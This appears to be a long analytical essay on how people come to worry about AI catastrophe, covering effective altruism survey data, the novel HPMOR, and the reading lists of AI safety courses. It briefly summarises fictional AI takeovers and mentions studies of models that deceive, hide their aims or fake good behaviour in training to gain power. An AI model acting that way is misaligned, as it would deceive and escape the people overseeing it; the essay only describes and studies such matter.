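Rose classed ten of the 34 items as rationalist. Respondents reported disliking these items, and being hindered by them, more often than the others, although some rationalist works scored well. This is slight evidence against the idea that newcomers absorb the material uncritically. Rose warns that the survey mainly covers success stories, so it would have missed most people whom the material put off entirely.

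### The EA surveys since 2014

The movement's own surveys are larger and open to anyone, and they show a big change over time. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, covers 813 people who said they could, "however loosely", be described as effective altruists. Of these, 255 (31%) had first heard of EA on LessWrong, more than twice as many as had first heard of it from a friend.

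LessWrong's true share was probably lower. The organisers promoted the survey on LessWrong but not on the websites of several other large EA organisations, and 288 of the 813 respondents reached it from LessWrong. If people who had discovered EA through LessWrong were twice as likely as everyone else to fill in the survey, correcting for that would cut LessWrong's share to about 19%, barely ahead of friends at 17%.

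Four years later, the organisers asked a larger sample "How did you first hear about Effective Altruism?" and allowed one answer each. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* reports 2,593 responses. A very large share of the people who first heard of EA up to about 2015 did so through LessWrong, but that share then fell. The movement's growth alone can't explain the fall, because fewer people arrived through LessWrong while the numbers from most other sources kept rising. 80,000 Hours introduced 9% of those who first heard of EA in 2016 and 25% of those who did so in 2018.

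Personal contacts led in *EA Survey 2022*, and they led again in 2024, when LessWrong's share was below 10%.

| Survey year | LessWrong | Personal contact | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 31.4% | 14.6% (friends) | 5.0% |
| 2018 | In the top three | 16% | In the top three |
| 2022 | Less common than before | 22.6% | 13.5% |
| 2024 | Under 10% | 17.9% | 15.8% |

In 2024, about 13% of respondents said they first heard of EA from a book, article or blog post, and 220 of them gave details. More than half of those 220 named Singer or the philosopher William MacAskill, who are best known in the movement for writing about how to help others effectively. Only 3.7%, or about eight people, named Yudkowsky, and Bostrom was not among the five authors most often named. These figures leave out people who found Yudkowsky's work through LessWrong, which had its own category.

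LessWrong's influence has declined less than its role as a first contact. When respondents could select everything that had been important in getting them involved, 44% chose LessWrong in 2014, and about 20% have done so since 2017. Some newcomers may also have encountered similar ideas on Scott Alexander's blog, which grew as LessWrong shrank. The blog introduced 8.4% of the 2024 sample to EA, but excluding respondents who found the survey through the blog lowers that figure to 4.6%.

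The critics' claim about entry is therefore much stronger for people who joined before about 2015 than for those who joined later. If the early texts raised later entrants' estimates, they mostly did so after those people had joined or through other people's retellings.

### Entering a movement and worrying about AI

Hearing about effective altruism is also different from hearing that AI might kill everyone. In 2014, 332 of the 813 respondents supported work on AI risk and 579 supported work on poverty, though people could choose as many causes as they liked. Later analysis of the survey series found that about 60% of longtermists had previously prioritized another cause. If someone joined to buy malaria nets and turned to AI three years later, the figures would show what first brought them to EA but not the text or person that convinced them about AI.

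A text's influence can also go uncounted when a friend recommended it. Rose credited the book in such cases, but respondents to the EA surveys chose a single source themselves, and some who chose "personal contact" explained that the person had sent them to a website. *Superintelligence* could in principle have convinced many people who never named it.

Figures on people entering AI safety are scarcer. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, has ranked the sources of its applicants in one round. Personal recommendations came first, followed by posts on X, the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and AI safety student groups. This ranking is more relevant than the EA surveys because everyone in the sample wanted to work on AI safety. But it covers how people found the programme, and many would have found it long after they began to worry. Only about a fifth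 of the participants in four recent programmes were undergraduates, so most had had some years to form a view.

MATS applicants and EA survey respondents were also interested enough to stay. Leaf's *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* covers people at an earlier stage, using answers from 63 British teenagers who had heard of EA. But they were all taking part in Leaf's own programmes, so they too had already shown some interest.

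### *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*

The most unusual entry text is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel whose plot does not involve AI. Yudkowsky published it online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. In his version, Harry was raised by an adoptive father who is a scientist, and he arrives at Hogwarts determined to find out how magic works by forming and testing hypotheses.

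Some of Yudkowsky's ideas about AI appear in disguise. The inscription on a magic mirror, read backwards, says that the mirror shows the viewer's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He had proposed it in 2004 as the goal to give a superintelligence. Near the end, Voldemort fears a prophecy that Harry will destroy the world, and forces him to swear a magically binding vow not to risk doing so. Voldemort's problem is a lot like trying to put limits on a powerful AI. A reader who had never heard of alignment could enjoy both scenes without noticing the connection to AI.

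The novel led people to the arguments about AI indirectly. Yudkowsky published it under the name "Less Wrong", and in his notes he directed readers who wanted to learn Harry's methods to the website and the Sequences. Those who followed his directions would reach the essays on alien minds and fragile values only after reading hundreds of thousands of words about how to think.

Most of the novel's readers did not go on to work on AI risk. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report put the novel's readership at hundreds of thousands or more. Even if a thousand out of 200,000 readers had gone on to such work, that would be only one in 200. Such a small minority is unlikely to be typical of readers in other ways, and its members may have been unusually open to arguments about AI before they read the novel. The selection effect could therefore be especially strong among people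 who came in through it.

A small fraction of a large readership can still matter if the people in it become influential. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the fund who also worked on LessWrong, wrote in the report that a substantial number of "top people in our community" had joined because of the novel. They included some grant recipients and some grantmakers. He also listed the novel with LessWrong and the Sequences among "some of the main reasons the x-risk community exists". Habryka was a well-placed insider, and his account supports Duncan's description of the novel as a recruiting pipeline better than any of the surveys do. But he gave no count, and people who love a book may overstate its influence.

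Elsewhere in the report, Habryka suggests how training in rationality could prepare someone to worry about AI. Discussing the workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, he writes that many early arguments about AI risk seemed "weird" because they were hard to test by experiment. He says they caught on only once a group of people had the skills and habits of thought to evaluate them.

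Habryka meant this as praise. A critic could reply that the community taught people to trust long chains of reasoning and then presented one that concluded in extinction. The novel could raise or lower a reader's estimate of the risk. Harry takes strange ideas seriously, which might make a reader more receptive to Yudkowsky's account of AI. But Harry also abandons hypotheses when their predictions fail, and a reader who learned that habit might ask what the theory of AI catastrophe predicts. To see which effect is larger, a researcher would need estimates from people who had finished the novel but not yet started the Sequences.

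### Copies for olympiad winners

Some people in the movement thought the novel so effective that they tried to get it to talented teenagers. In 2019, Mikhail Yagudin applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for $28,000 to give copies to participants in two mathematics competitions, the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. The fund's managers expected about 650 people to receive a copy, at roughly $43 each. They recommended the grant, but the Centre for Effective Altruism had to approve the fund's payments, and a private donor paid for the grant before the Centre decided.

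Habryka argued for the grant by saying that the winners were very able and young enough that they had not yet made many big commitments, such as which university to attend. His summary of what the novel teaches covers scientific reasoning, probability and concern for humanity's long-term future, and does not mention AI.

Commenters on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, objected that a fund that promises careful analysis had no evidence that this was among the best uses of $28,000. The novel was free online, and the printed version was about 2,000 pages long. Habryka replied that the aim should not be to recruit the winners into effective altruism. This does not fit easily with part of his original case, which began with how many leading members the novel had brought in. The pandemic also disrupted the plan by forcing the 2020 olympiad online.

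A much bigger distribution took place in Russia without money from EA funders. Mikhail Samin, who runs two small AI safety nonprofits, had raised money from the public to print 21,000 three-volume copies in Russian. Habryka was somewhat reassured because he believed Yagudin was coordinating with the team behind this edition, but Samin later denied any coordination.

About 11,000 of the Russian copies went to people who had backed the printing. In late 2022, Samin began sending others to winners of Russian and international olympiads who asked for one. In *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, he asked for ideas about what to do with the rest. He said he hoped to reach machine learning students at the Yandex School of Data Analysis, so that more people who understood the alignment problem would be in a position to help prevent an AI arms race.

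By January 2025, about 1,500 students and former students had received the novel, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. In *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, Samin (2025) complained that almost nobody had followed up with them. The one exception was an email about a fellowship, sent to some who were still at school, and a couple of them became fellows. Samin wanted someone to send the most promising winners a short summary of AI risk and offer them a call. His plan assumes that the novel makes people receptive but that someone still has to explain the danger afterwards.

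Two mathematics olympiad medallists disagreed about this in the comments. One had got into AI safety partly through reading the novel ten years earlier and thought the plan extremely reasonable. The other saw no value in giving the novel to potential alignment researchers and doubted that olympiad medallists were an especially useful audience. Another commenter, on LessWrong, said that picking out "high-value targets" sounded like a cult tactic. Samin answered that capable people should have the chance to learn about the problem and decide for themselves whether to work on it. How well this answers the charge depends on what the recipients read next. Some also asked for *Human Compatible*, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, or *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord. Both argue that AI could be an existential threat, so anyone who read them too would have seen the case for worry more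 than once.

In May 2026, Samin published readers' ratings in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR?*. More than half of those who rated the books gave them 10 out of 10. These readers had asked for the books, however, and liking a novel is very different from believing that AI will cause a catastrophe. Samin has contact details for a large group of readers, many of whom have had no further contact with the movement. Comparing their estimates of catastrophe with those of similar olympiad winners who never received the novel would give better evidence of its effect than the ratings do.

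### Stories that do depict AI

Yudkowsky also wrote fiction that makes his case about AI much more directly. In "That Alien Message" (2008), humans discover they live in a simulation run by slower, less intelligent beings. They work out the physics of the outside world from a few frames of video, trick their makers into building molecular machines for them, and take over. The plot is close to the takeover by mail-order DNA in his 2008 chapter, except that the reader sees it from the AI's side. "Failed Utopia #4-2", from the same month in 2009 as *Value is Fragile*, is about a superintelligence whose makers got its values nearly right. The AI moves men and women to different planets and gives each person a made-to-order partner, because it has calculated that this will make them happier.

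Other writers took up similar themes. In *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a My Little Pony fan fiction, a company tells a superintelligence to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It carries out the instruction by persuading people to upload their minds into a world of cartoon ponies, and eventually turns the Earth into computing hardware. Gwern Branwen's "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022) has a plot closer to modern machine learning. Its AI has read about AI disasters in its training data and begins to reason that it might be the AI in those stories.

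These stories present the danger far more vividly than the Harry Potter novel does, but they were much less likely to be anyone's first contact with it. Yudkowsky published his on the blogs where he was already making the argument in essays, so most of their early readers had probably already seen it. The EA surveys have no separate category for these stories, so anyone who did start with one would probably count under LessWrong or "book, article, or blog post".

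*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, reached far beyond that audience. This month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research until its systems are superhuman. The company then finds evidence that its latest model is working against it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company races on, and a few years later the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and builds a safer model, and humans survive, though a small group holds enormous power.

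The authors offered the scenario as their best guess at how the next few years might go, which makes it closer to a forecast than Yudkowsky's stories were. Yudkowsky's 2008 warning about detailed stories applies to it too. In the second ending people avoid extinction, but someone who reads only the first, or hears about it from a friend, could easily conclude that the authors had predicted the end of the world.

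Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, and 80,000 Hours made a video version that summer that drew millions of views. More people may therefore have come across the idea of AI catastrophe through *AI 2027* in a few months than through the Sequences in 15 years. *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, so it cannot explain high estimates that people already held before then. The 2020 survey and the 2024 EA survey also came before it, so it is unknown how many of its readers and viewers went on to work on AI risk.

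## What have courses and fellowships assigned to newcomers?

Since 2021, thousands of people have learned the arguments about AI risk through a course instead of finding the Sequences or *Superintelligence* on their own. Readers can use the syllabuses of those courses to check the critics' claim that counterarguments came late or not at all.

### How a reading group works

Most of these courses are reading groups. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how one of the earliest worked in late 2022 in *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*. Participants read for eight weeks, starting with an optional introduction to machine learning, and then spent several weeks on a project. Organisers put them in groups of four to six with similar knowledge of the subject. Each group met weekly for an hour and a half to discuss the readings with a facilitator.

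Participants prepared for about two hours before each meeting by doing the core readings and one exercise. Ngo also listed discussion prompts for the meeting and optional further readings.

Participants could therefore encounter an objection through a core reading, a prompt or another member of the group. Only a core reading gives everyone a version of the objection that its author has had time to work out. Otherwise, a lot depends on who is in the group, and beginners mostly argued with other beginners because organisers matched people by what they already knew.

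### From Cambridge to BlueDot Impact

AGI Safety Fundamentals began in 2021 as an online programme of EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group. Ngo wrote the syllabus and Dewi Erwan ran the programme. By late that year, a single cohort had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators from around the world. For the next round, the organisers offered each facilitator $1,000 for eight weeks of work at two or three hours a week.

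The programme grew into BlueDot Impact, which was founded in 2022 and which Erwan now leads. According to its *About us* page, 400 people took part in its first AI safety course that year, and it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. BlueDot has since raised $71 million. It now reports more than 10,000 alumni in one place and 12,000 people trained in another. Both totals include people who took biosecurity courses, so somewhat fewer will have studied the case for AI catastrophe.

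BlueDot's syllabuses also reach people who never enrol with it. Student groups at Harvard and MIT have run their own versions, according to *Governance course week 1 reflections*, a LessWrong post by someone who took both. AI Safety Collab (2025) offered local groups a choice of two ready-made eight-week courses, including BlueDot's governance course. A text that one curriculum designer makes compulsory can therefore reach readers in many cities.

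Most newcomers to BlueDot Impact now start with *AGI Strategy*, a free 25-hour course taken over five days or five weeks. According to the course page, each unit consists of three hours of reading and writing, followed by a two-hour video call with about eight other people and a facilitator who works on AI safety.

On the same page, BlueDot addresses people who have already "read some essays, watched the talks" and who doubt that AI developers have a serious plan. It also quotes Dario Amodei, who expects AI to surpass almost all humans at almost everything soon after 2027, and three other prominent people, including Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who express some fear about where AI is heading. Little on the page would attract a sceptic, so any survey of BlueDot's graduates would have to allow for a selection effect.

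### The 14 core readings of late 2022

Ngo divided his syllabus roughly in half, with the arguments for working on AI safety first and the proposed technical solutions second. Weeks 1 to 3 contain most of the case for worrying, in 14 core readings:

- Week 1, on AGI: Soares's "Four background claims"; two sections of Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles"; Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"; Steinhardt's "Future ML systems will be qualitatively different"; and Karnofsky's summary of a forecast of when AI will transform the world.
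- Week 2, on goals: "Specification gaming" by Krakovna and colleagues; "Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning" by Langosco and colleagues; chapter 7 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*; and three sections of Ngo's "The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective".
- Week 3, on threats and solutions: six pages of "Intelligence explosion: evidence and import" by Muehlhauser and Salamon; Christiano's "What failure looks like"; Steinhardt's "ML systems will have weird failure modes"; another section of "AGI safety from first principles"; and Christiano's "AI alignment landscape".

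By Ngo's estimates, all this takes about four hours and 25 minutes to read. None of the 14 argues that catastrophe is unlikely.

Several of them don't argue for catastrophe either. Sutton explains why general methods that use a lot of computing power have beaten hand-designed ones. Krakovna and Langosco describe real, fairly simple systems that did things their designers didn't want. Christiano's "AI alignment landscape" surveys ways to make AI go well. But together the readings lay out a series of steps in which AI becomes very capable, acquires the wrong goals and escapes human control, and no core author is included to show that one of those steps is weak.

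An earlier version of the syllabus, from late 2021, had 12 core readings in the same three weeks, none of them an opposing text. The main change over the year was in the kind of support the readings offered. Ngo replaced two theoretical pieces on how an AI might acquire its own goals with newer work, including Langosco's experiments.

Little of the late-2022 material comes directly from the early writers. Yudkowsky wrote none of the core readings, and Bostrom contributed one chapter. Their ideas mostly reached participants through later authors and Ngo's own introductions, where he sometimes stated them more strongly than they had. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, for example, is about what many agents would have reasons to seek. Ngo summarised it in one sentence, which participants read before the chapter: "almost all goals which an AGI might develop would incentivise it to misbehave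 badly".

### Disagreement in the further readings

Ngo did include disagreements, but as further reading. In week 3 he listed Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", warned that its author was among the most pessimistic alignment researchers, and followed it with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", a reply by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano is also worried, and his piece in that week's core reading describes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. His reply is valuable for deciding between a very high estimate and a moderately high one, but less so for judging whether 1% is about right.

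Two other optional texts questioned how suddenly AI would improve. In one, Christiano argued that progress would speed up continuously. In the other, Hanson predicted a shift to an economy that doubles every few weeks, which he thought more plausible than an intelligence explosion. Ngo introduced each text with a qualification. He pointed out that Christiano still expected "incredibly rapid growth" eventually, and that Hanson's view supported the broader claim that progress would speed up far more than almost anyone expects. Both remarks are accurate, but they meant that participants received each objection along with a reply to it, which is the pattern Gowers described.

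The history of one reading shows how a doubt can become less prominent in a syllabus without anyone deciding to suppress it. A participant in the first round of 2021 had assumed, from popular introductions such as Yudkowsky's and Wait But Why's, that any superintelligence would single-mindedly pursue a goal, and learned from the course that this wasn't logically necessary. When Ngo revised the list later that year, he made "Will humans build goal-directed agents?" optional, and the former participant pointed out that the required texts for week 2 now took such goals for granted. Ngo agreed that the question was important, said he had struggled to find a satisfactory reading on it, and added part of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. By late 2022 the Carlsmith report was in further reading as well.

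### Prompts that invite doubt

The discussion prompts are the best evidence that the course was not indoctrination. In week 1, Ngo asked participants for the most plausible ways the hypothesis that "we will eventually build AGIs which have transformative impacts" could be false, and how likely each was. In another prompt, he compared AGI to the arrival of advanced aliens, pointed out where the comparison fails, and asked how persuasive participants found it. He also suggested that they consider what evidence would change their expectations "in either direction".

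In later weeks, participants also discussed whether an AI that cared only about the near future would still seek power, and what might make deception by an AI likely or unlikely. In week 7 they considered how humanity had handled nuclear weapons and pandemics both better and worse than people would have expected. For the final project, they could review the evidence on a belief that affected whether they should work on alignment.

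But the week 1 prompt is only about whether AGI will arrive and change the world. No prompt in the first three weeks directly asks participants for the best argument that AGI would arrive and be safe. The week 2 question about Bostrom is whether he missed any important instrumental goals, which invites participants to extend his argument. Ngo also told participants that they didn't need to think about the prompts in advance. The course therefore assigned more than four hours of reading on the case for worry and left the case against to whatever a group of beginners could think of during a meeting.

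### Sceptics of fast progress join the lists

Opposing texts are easier to find on the lists of 2025 and 2026, and most are about how soon powerful AI will arrive. In February 2026, one session of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* had three required texts, all of them about disagreement, judging by their titles. One covered the common ground between *AI 2027* and its best-known alternative, "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Two texts that disagreed more sharply, "The case for multi-decade AI timelines" and "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", were optional.

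The balance was different in another session of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, on the intelligence explosion, as of April 2026. Its three required texts were "The Most Important Time in History Is Now", an article on how short even "long" forecasts had become, and the first part of the Wait But Why post that had introduced some newcomers to Bostrom's argument a decade earlier. The pieces on "AI as Normal Technology" were all optional. *Unit 2* of a BlueDot course on economics also lists "Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve" as optional.

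80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* lists work by sceptics of fast progress alongside the other readings, with no optional section. It includes Ege Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines and a conversation in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan disagree about the speed of AI progress. 80,000 Hours also says that it disagrees with some of the readings it recommends and thinks events are unlikely to move as fast as *AI 2027* describes.

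Doubts about the speed of AI progress address only part of the case for worry. Suppose a reader thinks superintelligence, once built, would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. If Erdil persuades this reader to expect superintelligence in 2060 instead of 2030, the reader's estimate of the risk over the next ten years should fall a lot, but the estimate for the century may hardly change. Erdil also co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the 2025 essay that attacks the case for catastrophe itself, but 80,000 Hours left it off the list.

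When a course introduces a sceptic can matter as much as whether it includes one. *CAIAC Papers Week 3* (2025), one member's notes from a reading group, shows that the group studied capability trends and catastrophic scenarios early on. Narayanan's argument that most technologies take decades to spread came up five weeks later, according to *CAIAC Papers Week 8* (2025). The note-taker took it seriously and called the choice between his approach and faster forecasts "genuinely uncertain", but also replied that slow progress "doesn't guarantee safe progress".

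### Hopeful texts

Newcomers now also read more about what could go right. By spring 2026, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course opened with 55 minutes on imagining a better future, and a later session in Unit 1 required "In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI". In one of BlueDot's introductory courses, Unit 3 covers the promise of AI before Unit 4 covers the risks. Participants in that course read "The costs of caution" and Amodei's optimistic essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which 80,000 Hours also recommends.

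This is a real change from 2022, and it makes the courses less gloomy. But it does little to supply the missing counterargument, because an author can believe that AI would cure most diseases if all went well and still give a high probability to things going badly. Amodei, who puts that probability at 25%, is an example. His essay tells readers what good AI could do, which is a separate question from how likely a catastrophe is.

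### Few texts dispute the danger itself

Texts arguing that advanced AI probably won't cause a catastrophe are still rare among required readings. Earlier, in winter 2023–24, the MATS programme for alignment researchers ran weekly strategy discussions for people who were expected to have taken the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. It made Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" a core reading and "AGI Ruin" itself optional, and advised anyone with time for only one to read Christiano's reply. The optional readings also included an essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, which argues that AI won't take over the world by out-strategising people.

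The MATS prompts were more probing than Ngo's. Scholars had to identify the premises of Holden Karnofsky's argument that AI could defeat all of humanity, work out which would have to be false for the conclusion to fail, and consider how plausible it was that he had made a mistake. A later week covered what a good future might look like, though MATS noted that attendance was "highly optional".

MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week course at MIT, assigns no work outside its weekly meetings, so participants are unlikely to get far beyond the core readings. The weeks closest to Ngo's case for worry are *Week 2* and *Week 3*, on how training can produce the wrong behaviour or the wrong goals, and *Week 4*, on threats. *Week 4* lists 24 texts, including recommended and further readings, and none of them sets out to show that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. The last of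 its five core readings is a video that 80,000 Hours based on *AI 2027*.

The table gives the number of required texts on each list, or of all texts where a list has no optional section.

| List | Texts counted | Texts arguing that catastrophe is unlikely | Most sceptical texts and their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo, late 2022, weeks 1–3 | 14 | 0 | Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky and Hanson on growth, both further reading |
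| MATS, winter 2023–24, weeks 1–3 | 17 | 0 | Christiano's reply, required; Barak and Edelman, optional |
| BlueDot Impact, two sessions, early 2026 | 6 | 0 | Common ground with "AI as Normal Technology", required in one session; multi-decade timelines, optional |
| MIT AI Alignment, spring 2026, weeks 2–4 | 13 | 0 | None |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | 11 | 0 | Erdil on timelines and the Cotra–Narayanan conversation, both on the main list |

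The zeros come from a strict test that excludes any reading that only weakens one step of the argument. Some excluded readings, such as Christiano's reply and Erdil's essay, could well lower a reader's estimate. The count also gives a five-minute blog post the same weight as a whole report.

The bigger change at MIT since 2022 is in the kind of evidence assigned. Six of the 13 core readings report experiments on language models, while none of Ngo's 14 did. One describes how OpenAI trained models to follow instructions better. The other five are about models that misled people, hid their aims or otherwise misbehaved in tests. Students can check results like these more directly than an analogy about aliens, and they may accept all of them and still think catastrophe unlikely. But they would also need to know how often models behave well in such tests, and a list made up mostly of failures is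 a poor guide to that.

MIT AI Alignment's stated aims for participants leave less room for doubt than Ngo's prompts did. Participants should be able to explain the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, and why both are "central to concerns" about advanced AI. They should also be able to evaluate how training on human feedback improves alignment "while still leaving important gaps", which presupposes that the gaps exist. The exception is *Week 1*, where participants should understand the main arguments for acceleration and for slowdown, and the further readings include the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

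Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave fellows on a strategy programme its *AI Futurism Reading List*. The compiler calls the selection opinionated and encourages readers to consider whether they agree with each text and how its predictions have held up. The week on AI takeover breaks the risk into steps, such as the chance that an AI has bad goals and the chance that it takes over if it does. Fellows gave their own probability that an AI would fake good behaviour in training to gain power later.

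Redwood Research listed the essay "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong" under one of those steps, but as optional reading. The conversation between Cotra and Narayanan was also optional. Redwood's fellows were not typical beginners. Asking people to estimate each step does at least show them where they disagree with the authors.

BlueDot has made the most direct attempt to fill the gap. In spring 2026, the outline of its main course in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* had no session on objections. By September, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* included one called "Examining the objections", followed by a session in which participants write their own assessment of the situation. The objections session is in the fourth of five units, after those on the race to AGI, the drivers of progress and the pathways to harm. The fourth unit is about strategy, so some of the objections may be to proposed remedies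 rather than to the danger. Participants still reach the session before they choose what to work on, when hearing an objection could be most useful.

### What participants and organisers have said

One person who took AGI Safety Fundamentals wished it had included more counterarguments to the classic case for AI risk, and had heard that Stanford's student group had changed the syllabus to add some. The same person came away better able to tell when prominent people disagreed and more confident about questioning those who knew more, which suggests that the course did not simply tell people what to think.

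A more worrying story comes from an introductory fellowship in effective altruism, which covers AI as one topic among several. In the first session, the organisers set out the basic arguments and invited criticism. When one newcomer offered some, they thanked him but gave no answer that satisfied him. In later sessions they built on the claims he had doubted without revisiting them. A friend of his relayed the story on the EA Forum, and we can't tell how common such experiences are.

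Someone replying on the forum pointed out that organisers should be especially keen to keep people like him, since those who spot a problem at once may be best able to make progress on alignment. If they leave, that adds to the selection effect among those who stay.

A critic of the same fellowship's syllabus counted five sections on causes that people might support, three of them about the long-term future, and found no critique of longtermism, even in a week about what the movement might be missing. The critic had raised this a year earlier with an organiser, who said it might have been an oversight and welcomed suggestions, but the critic never got round to sending any. Someone working on an update then agreed publicly that the syllabus should include critiques and asked which were best.

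Other participants have been happy with their courses. *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy course*, by someone who works on science and innovation in Nigeria, praises the course for treating AGI as a problem of incentives, coordination and weak institutions, and for moving on to what participants can do about it. AI Safety Collab reported an average satisfaction of 8.9 out of 10 and a completion rate of 63% for its earlier courses. The people most likely to have been unconvinced or annoyed may be among the 37% who didn't finish.

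### Was there anything better to assign?

The organisers' best defence is that they could find few strong opposing texts. The critic of the EA fellowship conceded that good, fully written-up critiques of longtermism were scarce and that none came to mind. Ngo had a similar difficulty in 2021 with the question of whether AIs would have goals at all.

In 2023, a university teacher posted a draft syllabus on AI risk to LessWrong. One commenter worried that nearly all the required reading came from the rationalist and EA communities, so students might not be able to tell accepted facts from the teacher's own opinions. Another suggested adding articles and tweets by Yann LeCun, who dismisses the danger. A third thought many of the prominent objections were so weak that assigning too many would feel like gloating.

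They had some support from Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer who had looked for a work arguing that superintelligence would pose only ordinary risks. He was surprised to find none as deep as the best writing on the other side, and could recommend just three short pieces: one by Anthony Zador and LeCun from 2019, one by Katja Grace from 2022 and one by David Krueger. A commenter noted that Grace and Krueger both work on AI safety and were testing their own side's case. Nielsen suggested that such works are scarce because "the sky is not falling" is not an obvious subject for a serious book.

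The defence explains why a syllabus of 2021 or 2022 contained no long opposing work, but not why none of the short ones was a core reading. Grace's essay came out before the end of 2022, and Hanson's half of the debate with Yudkowsky had been online since 2008. Ngo assigned other texts that took only five or fifteen minutes to read, so being short didn't rule a text out. An opposing text can also be useful even if it is wrong, since participants can learn a good deal about an argument by working out why an objection to it fails.

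The defence has also become weaker. Since 2025 organisers have been able to assign "AI as Normal Technology" or *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and philosophers have challenged instrumental convergence in academic papers. Some courses have the further excuse that they prepare people for jobs in AI safety, and so can skip the question of whether the risk is real. That is reasonable for a course on technical methods, but harder to accept for BlueDot's main course, which promises newcomers a clear way to think about the future of AI.

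A university class on AI in January 2026 fit a more even pairing of readings into one week. Students read "Machines of Loving Grace" for Tuesday, and *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" were assigned for Thursday. Discussion leaders had to read both Thursday texts, and the other students could choose one.

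## How could a reading list raise estimates without adding evidence?

A one-sided list could raise estimates by more than its arguments justify if readers give too much weight to the first arguments and numbers they see, don't allow for the side they haven't heard, or count the same point several times. A group's average estimate can also rise without anyone changing their mind, if the less worried members leave.

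### Order and anchoring

The order in which someone hears arguments shouldn't affect their final estimate. Three arguments that each double a reader's odds and three that each halve them cancel out, whichever set comes first. If people who read the case for catastrophe first end with higher estimates than people who read it second, the evidence can't explain the difference.

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) had 34 students read both sides of six legal disputes. Half read the plaintiff's arguments first and half read the defendant's first, and the order made no reliable difference to how the students expected other readers to vote. This is weak evidence against the idea that a course does harm by leaving objections until late, because the sample was small and each side's case took up only a paragraph or two.

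Participants in a course can go weeks before they read an objection. By then they may have formed a coherent story and may interpret later material to fit it, as people seem to do when they judge legal cases. One person who took AGI Safety Fundamentals before knowing much about AI recalled that parts of it hadn't made sense. This person gave the organisers the benefit of the doubt and assumed they had misunderstood the material.

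First impressions can also outlast a correction. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, reports that false information kept much of its influence after people learned it was false, especially if they had come up with their own reasons for believing it. Exercises that ask participants to explain why alignment is hard might entrench a belief in the same way. The comparison is loose, though, because the people in these experiments had learned false information, whereas the case for AI catastrophe is disputed.

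There is much more research on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they saw beforehand. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 measurements and reports an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, roughly 80% of people shown a high number would answer above the average of people shown a low one. The effect was weaker or absent when the number was random, when people saw it only in passing, or when they had an incentive to be accurate.

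When a newcomer hears that Yudkowsky puts the risk above 95%, part of any movement towards that figure is reasonable, because a well-informed person's belief is some evidence. But people also move towards numbers from sources they have reason to discount. *Anchoring effect* cites a 2001 study by Englich and Mussweiler in which the sentence the prosecutor demanded influenced trial judges, who had more than 15 years' experience on average, even though prosecutors have an obvious reason to aim high.

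Anchoring can also lower estimates of AI risk. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from the research group AI Impacts, describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, and estimated again. Their first estimates were substantially lower when they answered by pressing buttons, which included "<1%" and "1–5%", than when they used a slider or typed a number. The argument from expert opinion, which mentioned experts who gave extinction a 5% chance, did worst at raising estimates. The median estimate before reading was 11%, and a commenter suggested that the 5% figure had lowered people's estimates.

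Answering in percentages may itself push up low estimates, though it can't explain an estimate of 80%. A former believer in AI risk with a background in mathematics wrote that very small probabilities were hard to consider because it felt absurd to give a number with a long row of zeros after the decimal point. Another sceptic suspected that people say 5% when they mean only that they can't rule something out, and asked why they choose one in 20 rather than one in 1,000.

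### Hearing one side

People who know they have heard only one side seem to be bad at allowing for the other. In the main part of their experiment, Brenner and colleagues gave about a hundred other students the background to the same disputes and, in most cases, one side's arguments. The students then predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides would vote for the plaintiff. With each case, the researchers reminded them that those 20 people knew more than they did. The arguments added no facts to the background, so the other side's were not hard to guess.

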